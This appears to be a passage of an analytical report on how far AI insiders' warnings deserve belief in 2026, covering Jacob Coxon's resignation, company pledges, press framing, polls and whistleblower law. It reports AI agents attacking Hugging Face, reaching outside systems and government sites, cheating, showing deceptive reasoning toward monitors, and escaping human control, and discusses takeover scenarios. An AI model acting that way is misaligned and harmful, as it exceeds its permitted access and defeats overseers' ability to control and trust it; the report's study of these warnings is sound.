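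Neither company denied in its published reply that employees had these fears. OpenAI pointed to its new safety requirements. Anthropic said that the hardest safety work was still ahead and that it had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security. As of early December, it was too soon to tell whether the article would change anything at either company.

How much weight more than two dozen sources carry depends on the claim they support. They are first-hand witnesses, and two dozen is plenty to show that employees are worried and arguing about it. But that claim was hardly new. Nearly 900 people at the two companies had signed the July statement within about a day, so a diligent reporter could probably have found two dozen worried employees in November even if the newest models had behaved perfectly.

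The claim about deceptive reasoning, by contrast, depends on what happened in particular tests. Mills describes the sources as familiar with the internal debates, and some of the people who told Axios about those debates worked outside both companies. The article does not say how many had read the models' reasoning themselves, and those who only heard about it from colleagues are not extra witnesses. Even the first-hand witnesses at one company may all have seen the same test, in which case a flaw in it would have misled them all.

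For this kind of claim, it is therefore safer to count two sources, one for each company, than two dozen. With the ratio of 3 assumed earlier for a single employee, two independent sources would raise a listener's confidence from 10% to 50%, while 24 would make the listener nearly certain.

Even the two companies are not fully separate. Coxon had worked at both. Leike moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, as did William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, who signed the 2024 letter and the 2026 statement. Hubinger, Coxon, Robinson and the three safety staff whom OpenAI dismissed in October were also on the July list. These people belong to a small professional world that has discussed the same dangers for years, though they did not necessarily get their opinions from one another. The idea that advanced models will learn to deceive their monitors, for example, was common in that world long before any model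 did it, and people who expect deception may be quick to find it in an ambiguous transcript.

However, the companies train different models on different systems. If researchers at each had separately recorded the same behaviour, their findings would corroborate each other, whatever the researchers had read beforehand. An outside evaluator could check for the same behaviour in both companies' models by examining transcripts from each, without being told which ones the staff thought were suspicious.

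### Why 2026 was different

Leike, Adler and the 13 signers of 2024 had much the same worry as Coxon, but no company promised to slow down after they spoke. The order of events in 2026 helps narrow down why.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic reveals that its unreleased Mythos model can find and exploit software flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades |
| 4 June | Anthropic calls for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development |
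| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its agents attacked Hugging Face |
| 28 July | Employees publish *Pacing the Frontier* |
| 3 September | Sponsors of state AI safety laws call the summer's incidents a warning |
| 8 September | Coxon resigns |
| 9 September | Anthropic discloses a fourth case of its models reaching outside systems |
| By 12 September | Amodei publishes his essay and Altman matches his commitment |
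| 25 September | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models |
| 29 September | Company leaders sign the White House accord |
| 20 November | METR publishes new measurements of AI abilities |
| 1 December | The UK AI Security Institute reports that two models beat its hardest network test |

One possible explanation is that the number of people speaking up grew from 13 to well over a thousand. Their seniority is a weaker explanation. Leike had jointly led a major research team, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most celebrated scientists in the field, endorsed the 2024 letter. Coxon was junior to all three. A day or so before his posts, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had warned that AI's abilities were advancing faster than researchers' ability to monitor and control them. CNN mentioned this warning as background to a story about Coxon.

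Some of the new speakers were also the people who had to act. Amodei told The New York Times in February that he expected something to go wrong with somebody's AI system, and he signed the July statement. Coxon can't have persuaded him in September of a danger he had been describing all year. But once more than 100 million people had seen the posts, Amodei may have found it easier to defend a slowdown to investors and harder to explain to his staff why there wasn't one.

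Altman's quick reply supports the same conclusion. The July statement had said that competition discouraged each company from slowing down alone. Once Anthropic promised to slow down, OpenAI stood to lose less by doing the same, so Altman did not need to become more worried to follow. Less noble motives are also possible, since a joint slowdown would save the leading companies money and might protect their lead. Four subscribers to AI services have sued, alleging that it was an illegal agreement among competitors.

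The summer's incidents are a second explanation, but they did not start the talk of a slowdown. Anthropic had raised the idea in early June. Within days, OpenAI called for an international body that could slow development, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reported. The public did not hear about the Hugging Face incident until weeks after both statements.

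The incidents do seem to have turned talk into action. According to Axios, Altman said the Hugging Face attack was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that it had forced OpenAI to pause training. OpenAI paused again on 25 September, after its agents had reached government websites. State legislators were responding to the incidents before Coxon posted anything. In the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), they wrote that AI agents' hacking and cheating should be "a warning shot to us all".

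The timing supports Altman's account of the first pause, because the pause came before both the July statement and Coxon's resignation. People don't always give their true reasons, though, and an executive may prefer crediting a shocking event to admitting that employees had been right.

The mid-September pledges are much harder to explain. They came within four days of Coxon's posts, which suggests a connection. But Anthropic disclosed another incident in those four days, and Amodei may have begun the essay before Coxon resigned. We can't tell from the dates what prompted the pledges, but a dated draft of the essay would help.

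The closest thing to a controlled comparison is between Adler and Coxon. Both researchers resigned and announced that the companies were gambling with humanity's future. Adler did so before the incidents and Coxon after them, and Coxon drew a far greater reaction. This fits the idea that the incidents made people readier to listen. But in the 20 months between the two resignations, the models also became much more capable, many more people started using them, and over a thousand employees put their names to a similar concern.

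The warnings also asked for different things. By the time the 2024 letter came out, OpenAI had dropped the worst terms of its exit contracts, so the signers already had part of what they were asking for. They did not ask for a slowdown, so it would be unfair to count the lack of one as their failure.

The incidents probably did the most to change what companies and officials were willing to do, and Coxon's posts probably affected when they did it. I am much more confident in the first claim than in the second.

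### What outside tests can confirm

The third candidate is measurement by people outside the companies. The two most striking results came too late to influence anyone in September. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports on models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks, and METR finds that time horizons double about every 3.6 months.

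The UK AI Security Institute tests whether models can break into simulated company networks. In April 2026, a model beat the institute's small, weakly defended network for the first time. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models took over its most difficult network in every completed run, without human help. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from earlier in the year, had never taken over that network.

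Results of this kind, including the first time horizons and the April network test, were available before September and may have made officials more receptive. But Altman cited a breach, not a benchmark, as his reason for pausing.

The measurements do more to test the warnings than to explain the response. Coxon wrote that AI systems would soon be able to "hack anything". The institute's result is good evidence that he was right about the direction, but it does not show that AI systems will be able to hack anything. Nobody was defending the network, so it was an easier target than a hospital with a competent security team on duty. The models' safeguards were also off, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start.

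The tests also measure only what a model can do when somebody tells it to attack, so they don't address the more frightening half of the warnings, Coxon's fear of systems that would acquire power for themselves. Evidence on that risk has to come from incidents and from records of how models behave when they detect no monitoring. METR's 27-hour figure is for public models, so it doesn't apply to the unreleased ones that alarmed the Axios sources.

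Measurement can still make part of a forecast testable. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow about tenfold in a year, from 27 hours to roughly 270, or nearly seven working weeks. An insider who expects AI to escape human control within a few years presumably expects growth like this first, and could say so publicly now. If the figure were only 50 hours in November 2027, listeners would have good reason to trust the insider's timing less. If it reached 270, the insider would have been right about the pace of progress, but listeners would still have to decide whether to believe that AI will escape human control.

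## Press coverage, political attack and public opinion

Most people learn of a warning from journalists or from politicians responding to it, and both groups frame it. A journalist can focus on the danger or on the person alleging it, and can present the problem as one company's failure or as a fault in the whole industry.

### How journalists portray whistleblowers

Wahl-Jorgensen and Hunt (2012), in *Journalism, accountability and the possibilities for structural critique*, found that coverage of whistleblowers in the UK national press from 1997 to 2009 was mostly neutral or positive. Journalists tended to present whistleblowers as heroic and selfless, which helped to make their claims look legitimate. Cases that fitted the existing news agenda got the most coverage, so a true warning about a subject outside that agenda could easily have gone unnoticed.

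Leaks about national security divide journalists more. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for US intelligence, leaked documents about mass surveillance. *Framing Edward Snowden* (Di Salvo and Negro, 2016) found that The New York Times, The Guardian and two newspapers in China differed in how they portrayed him, using the categories of hero, victim, villain, whistle-blower and mole. *Treasonous Patriot* (McLoud, 2015) compared the coverage of Snowden with that of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, in 1971. Commentators overwhelmingly called Ellsberg a patriot and Snowden a traitor, though Ellsberg said they were exactly alike. Both men leaked genuine documents, so neither label would have helped a reader judge what the documents showed.

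News stories that focus on the individual can also neglect the larger claim. *The ethical resister's last resort*, a thesis about the national security whistleblower Sibel Edmonds, found that news stories almost completely ignored her allegations of systemic wrongdoing, although she had emphasised them. Nearly all of the few stories that covered them described a system failing to meet its own aims, and almost none questioned whether the national security establishment was legitimate. The press could miss the main point of Jacob Coxon's warning in the same way, because he blamed a race between companies and not a rogue manager at one of them.

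Two leaks from Facebook suggest how much a leak's impact depends on its subject. *A tale of two Facebook leaks* (Soni, 2021) describes how Sophie Zhang, a former data analyst at the company, gave The Guardian a trove of documents several months before Frances Haugen became famous for her own leak. Zhang's documents showed Facebook ignoring disinformation and harassment in countries such as Azerbaijan and Honduras, where leaders faked their own popularity online. Her leak had much less impact than Haugen's.

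Valderrama Barragán (2024), in *Plataformas en tela de juicio*, analysed 2,133 news items about Haugen's leak, nearly all in English, and interviewed 20 people, including journalists and activists. The coverage focused mainly on Haugen and on Instagram's effects on teenagers' mental health. Valderrama Barragán argues that the people publicising the leak deliberately stressed the few harms most likely to bring about regulation, and that this kept attention on the United States and Europe. Both women had internal documents, so the type of evidence can't explain why one leak had so much more impact. Haugen also had a television interview, a Senate hearing and a large group of news organisations working on her material, so the subject of her leak may not fully explain the difference either.

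### Does the portrayal affect belief?

These studies of coverage don't show what readers believed. *Stakeholders’ Attributions of Whistleblowers* (Richardson and Garner, 2022) reports an experiment with university alumni and members of student fraternities and sororities. It varied whether a whistleblower had altruistic or selfish motives and whether the whistleblower had taken part in the wrongdoing. Both groups found an innocent whistleblower more credible than a complicit one. The fraternity and sorority members also found altruistic whistleblowers more credible than selfish ones.

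Preferring to believe insiders who took no part in the wrongdoing could mislead people, because those who did take part often know the most about it. An engineer who switched off a safeguard, for example, knows firsthand that it was off. A selfish motive is a better reason for doubt, because it makes lying more likely.

Readers' politics may also affect whom they trust. *Examining Audience Trust of Official Source and Whistleblower Information Disclosure* describes an online experiment that varied whether the source in a single news story was a whistleblower or an official, and a man or a woman. Conservatives trusted whistleblowers more than officials, and liberals did the opposite. Readers trusted women more than men in nearly all versions, contrary to what research on prejudice against women who speak up would predict. These results are preliminary, and whether each group trusts whistleblowers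 or officials more might change with the story or the party in power.

Anyone accused by a whistleblower has a reason to talk about the whistleblower. Martin's *Strategy for public interest leaking* lists five ways employers reduce public outrage over a leak: they hide the activity, discredit the leaker, reinterpret what happened, use official procedures that look fair, and intimidate the leaker and any supporters. The list helps readers recognise these tactics but not judge who is right, because an innocent employer would also dispute the story, question the leaker's motives and open an inquiry.

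Portraying the insider as a hero has a related weakness. If readers believe a claim because the insider seems selfless, an embarrassing fact about the insider will make them doubt the claim, even when it rests on records the insider didn't write.

### One resignation in three styles

News outlets based their reports of Coxon's resignation on the same series of posts, so differences between their stories come mostly from the journalists. The Associated Press wrote a story that several outlets ran. MPR News, a public radio network, gave it a plain headline, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Fortune ran the story under a headline saying that Coxon had quit "in alarm at what he saw", though the story doesn't describe anything specific that he saw.

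Gura (2026) called the posts a "viral rant" in *AI Could 'Kill Us All' by 2030, Whistleblower Warns in Chilling Message*, an article for the tabloid site RadarOnline. Futurism, a technology site with a sardonic style, mentioned the resignation ten days later in a story about a poll, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026).

| Story | Coxon's role or manner | The claim about extinction | Doubts and replies |
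|---|---|---|---|
| AP, in Fortune | A researcher with concerns | Some developers believe AI could threaten human life by the end of the decade | Sceptics' view that such warnings are publicity, Coxon's denial, no immediate comment from the companies |
| Gura, RadarOnline | A whistleblower on a "rant" | In the headline, AI could "kill us all" by 2030 | Coxon's denial only |
| Landymore, Futurism | A researcher who "stirred the pot" | People building AI believe it could kill us all | A poll finding on whether such warnings are publicity |

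Coxon had written about what the people building AI "earnestly believe". The AP softened this by attributing the belief to "some" of them and by replacing the death of everyone with a threat to human life. RadarOnline's headline strengthened it by leaving out the developers, which turned a claim about their beliefs into a forecast. Someone who saw only that headline and thought the forecast was absurd might have dismissed Coxon without considering his claim about what developers believe, which was the one he was best placed to make.

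The tabloid RadarOnline quoted far more of the posts than the AP. It reported Coxon's view that many people at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake, while people at Anthropic understood it but thought nobody else would act responsibly. It also reported that he thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models. But the story gave readers less help in judging his argument, because it included no reply from either company and wrongly said he had worked at both until that week.

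The most useful fact for judging the warning was probably that colleagues agreed with it. The AP mentioned two who agreed but didn't give their names or jobs. Stanciuc, writing for the technology news site The Next Web, gave Evan Hubinger's name and job in the story's summary.

### Too vague to believe

Critics often complain that AI warnings lack specifics. The journalist Casey Newton made the case well in Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, published on the day of the Right to Warn letter in June 2024. He wrote that anyone hoping for shocking allegations would probably be disappointed. He found one specific complaint in The New York Times' story about the letter. According to Daniel Kokotajlo, some staff thought that Microsoft had put a new version of GPT-4 into Bing before anyone had tested it properly, which Microsoft denied. Newton also objected that people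 who sign such letters don't connect their fears to particular products or decisions, and have little to say about what safe development would look like.

Newton himself gave the signers' best reply, that confidentiality agreements prevented them from saying more. If that is right, an employee with damning evidence and an employee with none might have signed the same letter, so its vagueness is not much evidence against it. But this only excuses the lack of evidence, so a listener who thought there was a 10% chance that a company was hiding a serious danger still had little reason to raise that figure. The reply also doesn't answer the whole complaint, because the signers could have described a safe way to release a model without revealing any secrets.

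More detail doesn't always make a warning more believable. On the same day as the letter, Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had reportedly dismissed for leaking, published a 165-page paper on the path to superintelligence. Platformer preferred it to the letter as a fuller account of the problem, but noted that its hypotheses were still untestable. Kokotajlo's complaint about Bing took one sentence, and the release and testing records could have settled it. An insider who wants outsiders to believe a warning should give them a claim they can check, even if it is short.

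The complaint is weaker now than it was in 2024, when Newton could fairly write that the harms of language models over the past year had been more funny than terrifying. Since then, OpenAI's agents have attacked Hugging Face, and David Robinson has described a specific alarm that failed to stop a training run. But the complaint still applies to Coxon's posts, which contained no more evidence about any particular model than the letter did.

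### Danger as advertising

A company that calls its product dangerous also implies that it is powerful. In its story about Coxon, the AP noted that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might pay more for a technology that sounds unstoppable. Warnings can also lead to regulations that only large companies can afford to follow. Because of these incentives, an executive's statement that AI could end humanity is weak evidence on its own.

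Frightening people is a risky way to sell shares, and executives who wanted only to impress investors could have talked about curing diseases instead. On 14 September, two days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, stock prices slipped because companies might buy fewer chips and build fewer data centres.

The theory that warnings are marketing fits employees who resign less well than it fits executives, because someone who has left a company is no longer paid or promoted for publicizing it. Coxon also wrote that executives and senior researchers often tone down their fears in public but speak more freely in private. If the warnings were advertising, the public statements should be the more alarming ones. An investigator with access to executives' messages could compare them with what the same people told journalists, which would test the theory much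 better than arguing about motives.

A resignation doesn't rule out self-interest. A former employee who keeps shares still gains if the price rises, and some people enjoy fame. Self-interest is least convincing as an explanation when the employee has put shares at risk, as Kokotajlo did, or has asked for something that would cost the company a great deal, as Coxon did when he raised the idea of a temporary ban.

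A warning can be good publicity and still be true. Anthropic presumably benefited from the attention when it announced the software flaws that its Mythos model had found, but the software's maintainers could check whether the flaws existed.

### The charge of a hoax

On 14 September President Trump posted that the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was a "HOAX". He added that only China was happy about the conspiracy against AI and data centres, and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, reports that Trump grouped the warnings with climate change and the investigation into his links with Russia, and accused Democrats of stoking the panic.

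David Sacks, an influential adviser to Trump on AI, had described a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials. After Coxon's posts, Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" (psychological operation) connected to the election season and the growing threat from open-source AI.

Parts of this criticism deserve a serious answer. Coxon resigned eight weeks before the midterm elections. Leading companies could gain from rules that slowed competitors who give their models away. If the same few donors had paid for most of the warnings, listeners would also be right to treat the warnings as coming from fewer independent witnesses.

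However, evidence of coordination would show how a warning spread but not whether it was false. OpenAI itself disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, and outside investigators examined the records. The timing also doesn't fit an election stunt very well, since Anthropic had called in early June for a way to pause AI development. The people asking for more government oversight included Elon Musk, one of the biggest donors to Trump's 2024 campaign.

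A conspiracy theory is also very hard to disprove, which makes it a convenient defence. *The Conspiracy Theory Defense in Response to Whistleblower Accusations* (Beggan, 2021) analyses how someone accused of wrongdoing can discredit a whistleblower by claiming that the whistleblower is part of a conspiracy. Listeners who accept this claim can become more suspicious of a warning when more people support it. Hubinger's agreement with Coxon, which others would see as corroboration, could look to them like proof of a larger plot. Listeners can protect themselves by asking people who allege a conspiracy what evidence would change their minds.

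Trump also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". He meant to criticize their business sense, but if the regulation would ruin them, they are arguing against their own interests, which is a reason to think them sincere. Critics who call the warnings a sales technique believe the companies expect to profit. The same request for regulation can't both bankrupt the companies and enrich them, so no one can consistently use both arguments.

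People on the other side have motives too. Jensen Huang, who agreed with Trump that the alarm was excessive, runs Nvidia, which would lose chip sales in a slowdown. Trump's administration had already fought with Anthropic, and the Pentagon had tried to label the company a security risk. These motives don't show that Trump and Huang were wrong about the danger, just as Sacks's theory doesn't show that Coxon was wrong.

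Such attacks may discourage future insiders from speaking up more than they change what people think of the insider being attacked. In 2019 Trump repeatedly attacked an anonymous intelligence official who had reported his dealings with Ukraine. Mother Jones' *Federal Workers Less Likely to Report Corruption After Attacks on Whistleblower* (2019) describes a Government Business Council poll that found federal workers less willing to report wrongdoing afterwards. The poll measured what people said they would do, and federal workers have more to fear from a president than AI researchers do. Trump's attacks in September 2026 were also aimed mainly at chief executives, though a junior engineer might still reasonably wonder what would happen to someone with less protection.

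### Crying wolf

Another reason people give for ignoring AI warnings is that the harms predicted in earlier ones did not happen. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a language model that is weak by today's standards, because it feared misuse. It released the model that November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse, and sceptics have cited the episode ever since.

A record of false alarms is a legitimate reason to give a warning less weight. In the earlier example, one employee's warning raised a listener's belief from 10% to 25%, assuming a false alarm rate of 10%. If experience showed that the rate was 20%, the same warning would raise belief only to 14%. An authentic test log would still raise it to 85%, because a log's reliability doesn't depend on how often people have been wrong before.

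The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes in the United States from 1986 to 2004 killed and injured more people in areas with more false alarms. Expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher where the false alarm rate was one standard deviation higher. But AI warnings are much rarer than tornado warnings, and people seldom agree about which of them were false, whereas everyone knows within an hour or so whether a tornado came.

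OpenAI said only that GPT-2 might be misused, so its decision was a precaution, not a failed prediction. Some warnings also look false because people acted on them. Programmers spent years fixing software that couldn't handle dates after 1999, and because little went wrong on 1 January 2000, many people remember the "millennium bug" as a panic over nothing.

The more confident a forecaster's warnings were, the more it counts against the forecaster when no accident happens. Suppose someone warns on five separate occasions that there is a 20% chance of a serious accident, and none happens. If the forecasts were right and the risks were independent, the chance of no accidents was 33%, so their absence is only weak evidence against the forecaster. If the forecaster had put the risk at 90% each time, that chance would have been 1 in 100,000, and listeners should stop paying attention.

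Nobody would be around to see a forecast of human extinction come true, so the record of such forecasts can only contain failures and forecasts that haven't yet fallen due. It can't show whether the forecasters are reliable, and their shorter-term predictions are a better guide. Amodei wrote on 12 September that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet in 6 to 12 months, or between March and September 2027. He was worried about what AI could do without the necessary guardrails, so he would not be proved wrong if no takeover happened by then. Many people would probably still count the warning as a false alarm. It would be easier for them to judge it fairly if he had named a test that he expected the models to pass by that date.

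Listeners also tend to blame a whole group for one member's mistake. It makes some sense to judge AI insiders by how often the group has been wrong, because most individuals have no record of their own. But Coxon had nothing to do with holding back GPT-2, and the group's record also includes the summer's attacks, when some AI agents escaped human control as insiders had warned they might.

### What the polls asked

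Four American polls came out in the month after Coxon's posts. Politico published its survey of more than 2,000 adults on 16 September, and Landymore summarised the results. A CBS News poll, described in the network's *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), followed two days later. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported a national poll of adults, and Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported a poll by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research.

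| Poll | Published in 2026 | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico | 16 September | The chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity | About two-thirds: at least "moderate"; 17%: "almost certain"; 22%: very small or none |
| CBS News | 18 September | AI models acting on their own to harm people | Most people worry about it |
| Quinnipiac | 30 September | Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat, 25% not so or not at all |
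| AP-NORC | 8 October | The speed of AI development | 64%: "too fast" |

The results look consistent, but some questions take much less concern to agree with than others. A person can be "somewhat concerned" about something that could "potentially" happen while thinking it very unlikely. A person can also think AI is developing too fast because they worry about jobs, which was a concern in the CBS News poll. Futurism said in a headline that most Americans were "terrified", but people can see a moderate chance of disaster without being terrified of it.

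Voters were less divided by party than Trump's posts might suggest. In Politico's poll, 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 60% of Trump's saw at least a moderate risk, and the two groups were equally likely to be almost certain. They disagreed more about what to do. Harris's voters preferred a pause in development to continuing for the potential benefits by 58% to 28%, and Trump's voters by 44% to 40%.

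Politico published these figures two days after Trump's posts about a hoax, so it probably did most of the interviews before he posted. The poll therefore doesn't show whether his supporters believed him. Quinnipiac published its poll later but asked a different question, so comparing the two doesn't show this either. To find out, a pollster would need to ask Republicans the same question before and after an attack like Trump's.

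Respondents in several of the polls wanted restraint but not an end to AI. The CBS News poll found that Americans wanted to slow development rather than stop it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 47% wanted companies to slow down, and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. Eighty-six percent supported requiring companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development.

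### Trust in the people giving the warnings

Quinnipiac also asked how much people trusted the leaders of AI companies. 3% trusted them a lot, 21% had some trust, 29% answered "not so much" and 45% had none at all. The question covered only leaders, so it doesn't show what people think of the researchers who work for them or who resign in protest. Distrust of a company's leaders might make people more likely to believe an employee who criticises the company, or it might extend to the employee.

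Although 74% of people distrust AI executives, 73% share a concern that several of those executives have voiced. Since the percentages add up to 147, at least 47% of respondents were both distrustful and concerned. Many of them may be worried because they distrust the people in charge, and others may have got their concern from films, friends or their own use of AI.

Politico came closer to asking whether people believed the warnings. It found that 26% thought AI leaders were warning about the risk to humanity as a marketing stunt. This doesn't support Landymore's conclusion that the public was largely "buying what AI leaders are saying", because the other 74% probably included people with no opinion and people who thought the leaders were sincere but mistaken. The question was also about leaders, and the marketing theory fits them better than it fits employees who resign.

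### Why worry is not proof of belief

In September, Quinnipiac found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, while 34% expected more good than harm. These figures had changed little since Quinnipiac asked the same question in a poll published on 30 March. Between the two polls, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, more than a thousand AI workers signed a public statement, and Coxon's posts reached a very large audience.

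This shows that most of the pessimism about daily life existed before the summer, so Coxon did not cause it. The warnings could still have persuaded some people, because someone who came to fear an AI takeover might also expect AI to be useful at work next week.

People may also be worried about a different danger from the one an insider warned of. When Quinnipiac asked people which concerned them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents doing harm on their own. Coxon warned mainly about AI systems gaining power for themselves. Many of the 52% would still be worried about AI if they had read his posts and did not believe them.

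A reader can also believe a warning without sharing the worry. They could accept Coxon's claim that many developers fear for humanity's survival, but attribute that fear to the developers having spent too long talking to one another.

To find out whether people believed him, a pollster would have to ask whether they had heard the warning, whether they thought each of its claims was true, and what they had thought before hearing it. A better test would be to show the posts to a random half of the respondents and compare their answers with the other half's. If 73% of both halves said they were concerned about human survival, the posts would have made no measurable difference to that concern, however many people had seen them.

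## What the law and company policies protect

Whistleblower law affects how much evidence comes with a warning. An insider with legal protection can give their name, hand over a test log and answer an official's questions. Without that protection, they have good reason to stay anonymous, withhold documents or say nothing. An authentic log should persuade a listener far more than an employee's unsupported word.

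When protection makes speaking less risky, an insider's willingness to speak is weaker evidence of sincerity. A listener should accept that loss if protection lets the insider share the log. Colleagues' silence is also more reassuring when the law leaves them free to talk.

### One engineer and one test

Suppose an engineer at a Californian AI company watches an unreleased model break into a copy of a hospital's network without human help, during a test that the company's own policy required. The company recorded the result honestly. Managers plan to release the model next month, with safeguards that the engineer thinks a competent criminal could get round. The engineer wants to send the test log to a government official.

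The company probably hasn't broken any American law. Merken and Scarcella (2026) report in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that a company may have no clear duty to disclose alarming behaviour in a test if there was no data breach, harm to consumers or effect on investors. Most state whistleblower laws protect only reports of lawbreaking, so the engineer needs a law that also protects reports of danger.

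Under each of the laws and bills below, an insider needs a reasonable belief that the danger is real, not proof, so a protected warning can still be wrong.

| Law or bill | Who is protected | Dangers covered when no law is broken | Who may receive the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic risks only | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers, some colleagues |
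| New York's Labor Law 740, in its present form since January 2022 | Employees, former employees, individual contractors | Substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety | A supervisor and, usually after that, any public body |
| EU Whistleblower Directive, applied to the AI Act since August 2026 | Almost anyone with a working relationship, past or present | None, though "breach" has a broad meaning | Employer, authorities and, in some cases, the public |
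| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a US federal bill | Employees, former employees, contractors | A failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger | Supervisors able to act, regulators, Congress |

### California's threshold

*Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

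The engineer could have trouble with both parts of this definition. An attack that shut down a hospital might well kill patients, but it would be hard to show that a single attack could kill or seriously injure more than 50. The engineer is also worried about a criminal using the model, and according to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, an attack directed by a human does not count, however large. If the test had shown that the model could help someone make a biological weapon, human misuse would have counted.

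Protection also depends on the engineer's job. SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic risk only if they are "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A safety tester probably qualifies, but a product engineer who read the same log might not. According to LawAI, the phrase could cover everyone who works on information security or only a few members of a safety team, and a court may have to decide which.

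San Francisco Public Press reports that earlier drafts protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer, and that lawmakers replaced this with narrower wording between 2 and 5 September 2025, days before the final votes. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for legislators, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists the removal of contractors among the changes made to address opponents' concerns. It notes that outside red-teamers and auditors therefore have no protection under the bill. Companies often hire contractors to attack their models, so the person who ran the hospital test could easily be unprotected.

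The law lets the employees it covers report a risk before anyone is hurt, but some critics have made it sound even narrower than it is. San Francisco Public Press wrote that the law protects employees only after harm has occurred, except for those who predict a catastrophe, and its comparison table lists warnings before harm as "not protected". Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, also objected that a concern should not have to result in death or injury to be worth reporting. Under the statute, most critical safety incidents do involve actual harm, but that definition is used to decide which employees are covered. Even so, Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, sounded unsure when a reporter asked about reporting before harm, and replied, "I think it would be before or after."

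Process claims get much more protection under SB 53. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and follow it, and it forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Because violations are illegal, California's general whistleblower statute protects any employee who reports them to the government. Bommasani and colleagues wrote in 2025, before SB 53 passed, that a company could breach its own safety policy without breaking any law. If the company in the example had skipped the hospital test or lied about the result, even the product engineer would have been protected for reporting it to the government. Process claims, often the best-protected warnings in California, are also the easiest for officials to confirm.

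A protected report may still achieve little. LawAI points out that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law. It also says that both the attorney general and the state's Office of Emergency Services need specialists who can judge such reports. An official who can't interpret the engineer's log would have to rely on the engineer's word or the company's.

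SB 53's protection against retaliation is strong on paper. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. This helps employees challenge a pretext for dismissal, because the company usually holds the records. But the protection covers only reports to the recipients named in the law. Those would not include an outside evaluator such as METR, the kind of contact at issue in OpenAI's October 2026 dismissals. LawAI notes that the state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, or 0.002% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as a large developer. A lawsuit by the employee could cost the company much more.

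### New York's older and broader law

A New York law that isn't about AI protects warnings like the engineer's. The New York State Department of Labor's *Notice of Employee Rights, Protections, and Obligations Under Labor Law Section 740* reproduces the text, which covers anything an employee reasonably believes to be a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". The law sets no minimum number of deaths, and it also protects former employees and individual contractors. The engineer could take the log to a regulator, a prosecutor or a state legislator.

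The engineer would normally have to tell a supervisor first and give the company a reasonable chance to fix the problem. Exceptions include cases where the danger is imminent and serious, where the employee reasonably believes the company would destroy evidence, and where the supervisor already knows and won't act. The last exception would probably apply here, because managers have seen the result and are going ahead with the release. A bigger obstacle is that the engineer works in California, and New York's employment law is unlikely to cover someone who doesn't work in New York.

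The RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier models, originally included special protections for AI workers, both employees and contractors. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version left them out. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

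This loss matters less than it might seem, because the final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), leaves existing rights intact, and Section 740 is in some ways better than anything in SB 53. From 1 January 2027, the RAISE Act will also make it illegal for a large developer to ignore its own safety framework, which adds to the violations of law that employees can report.

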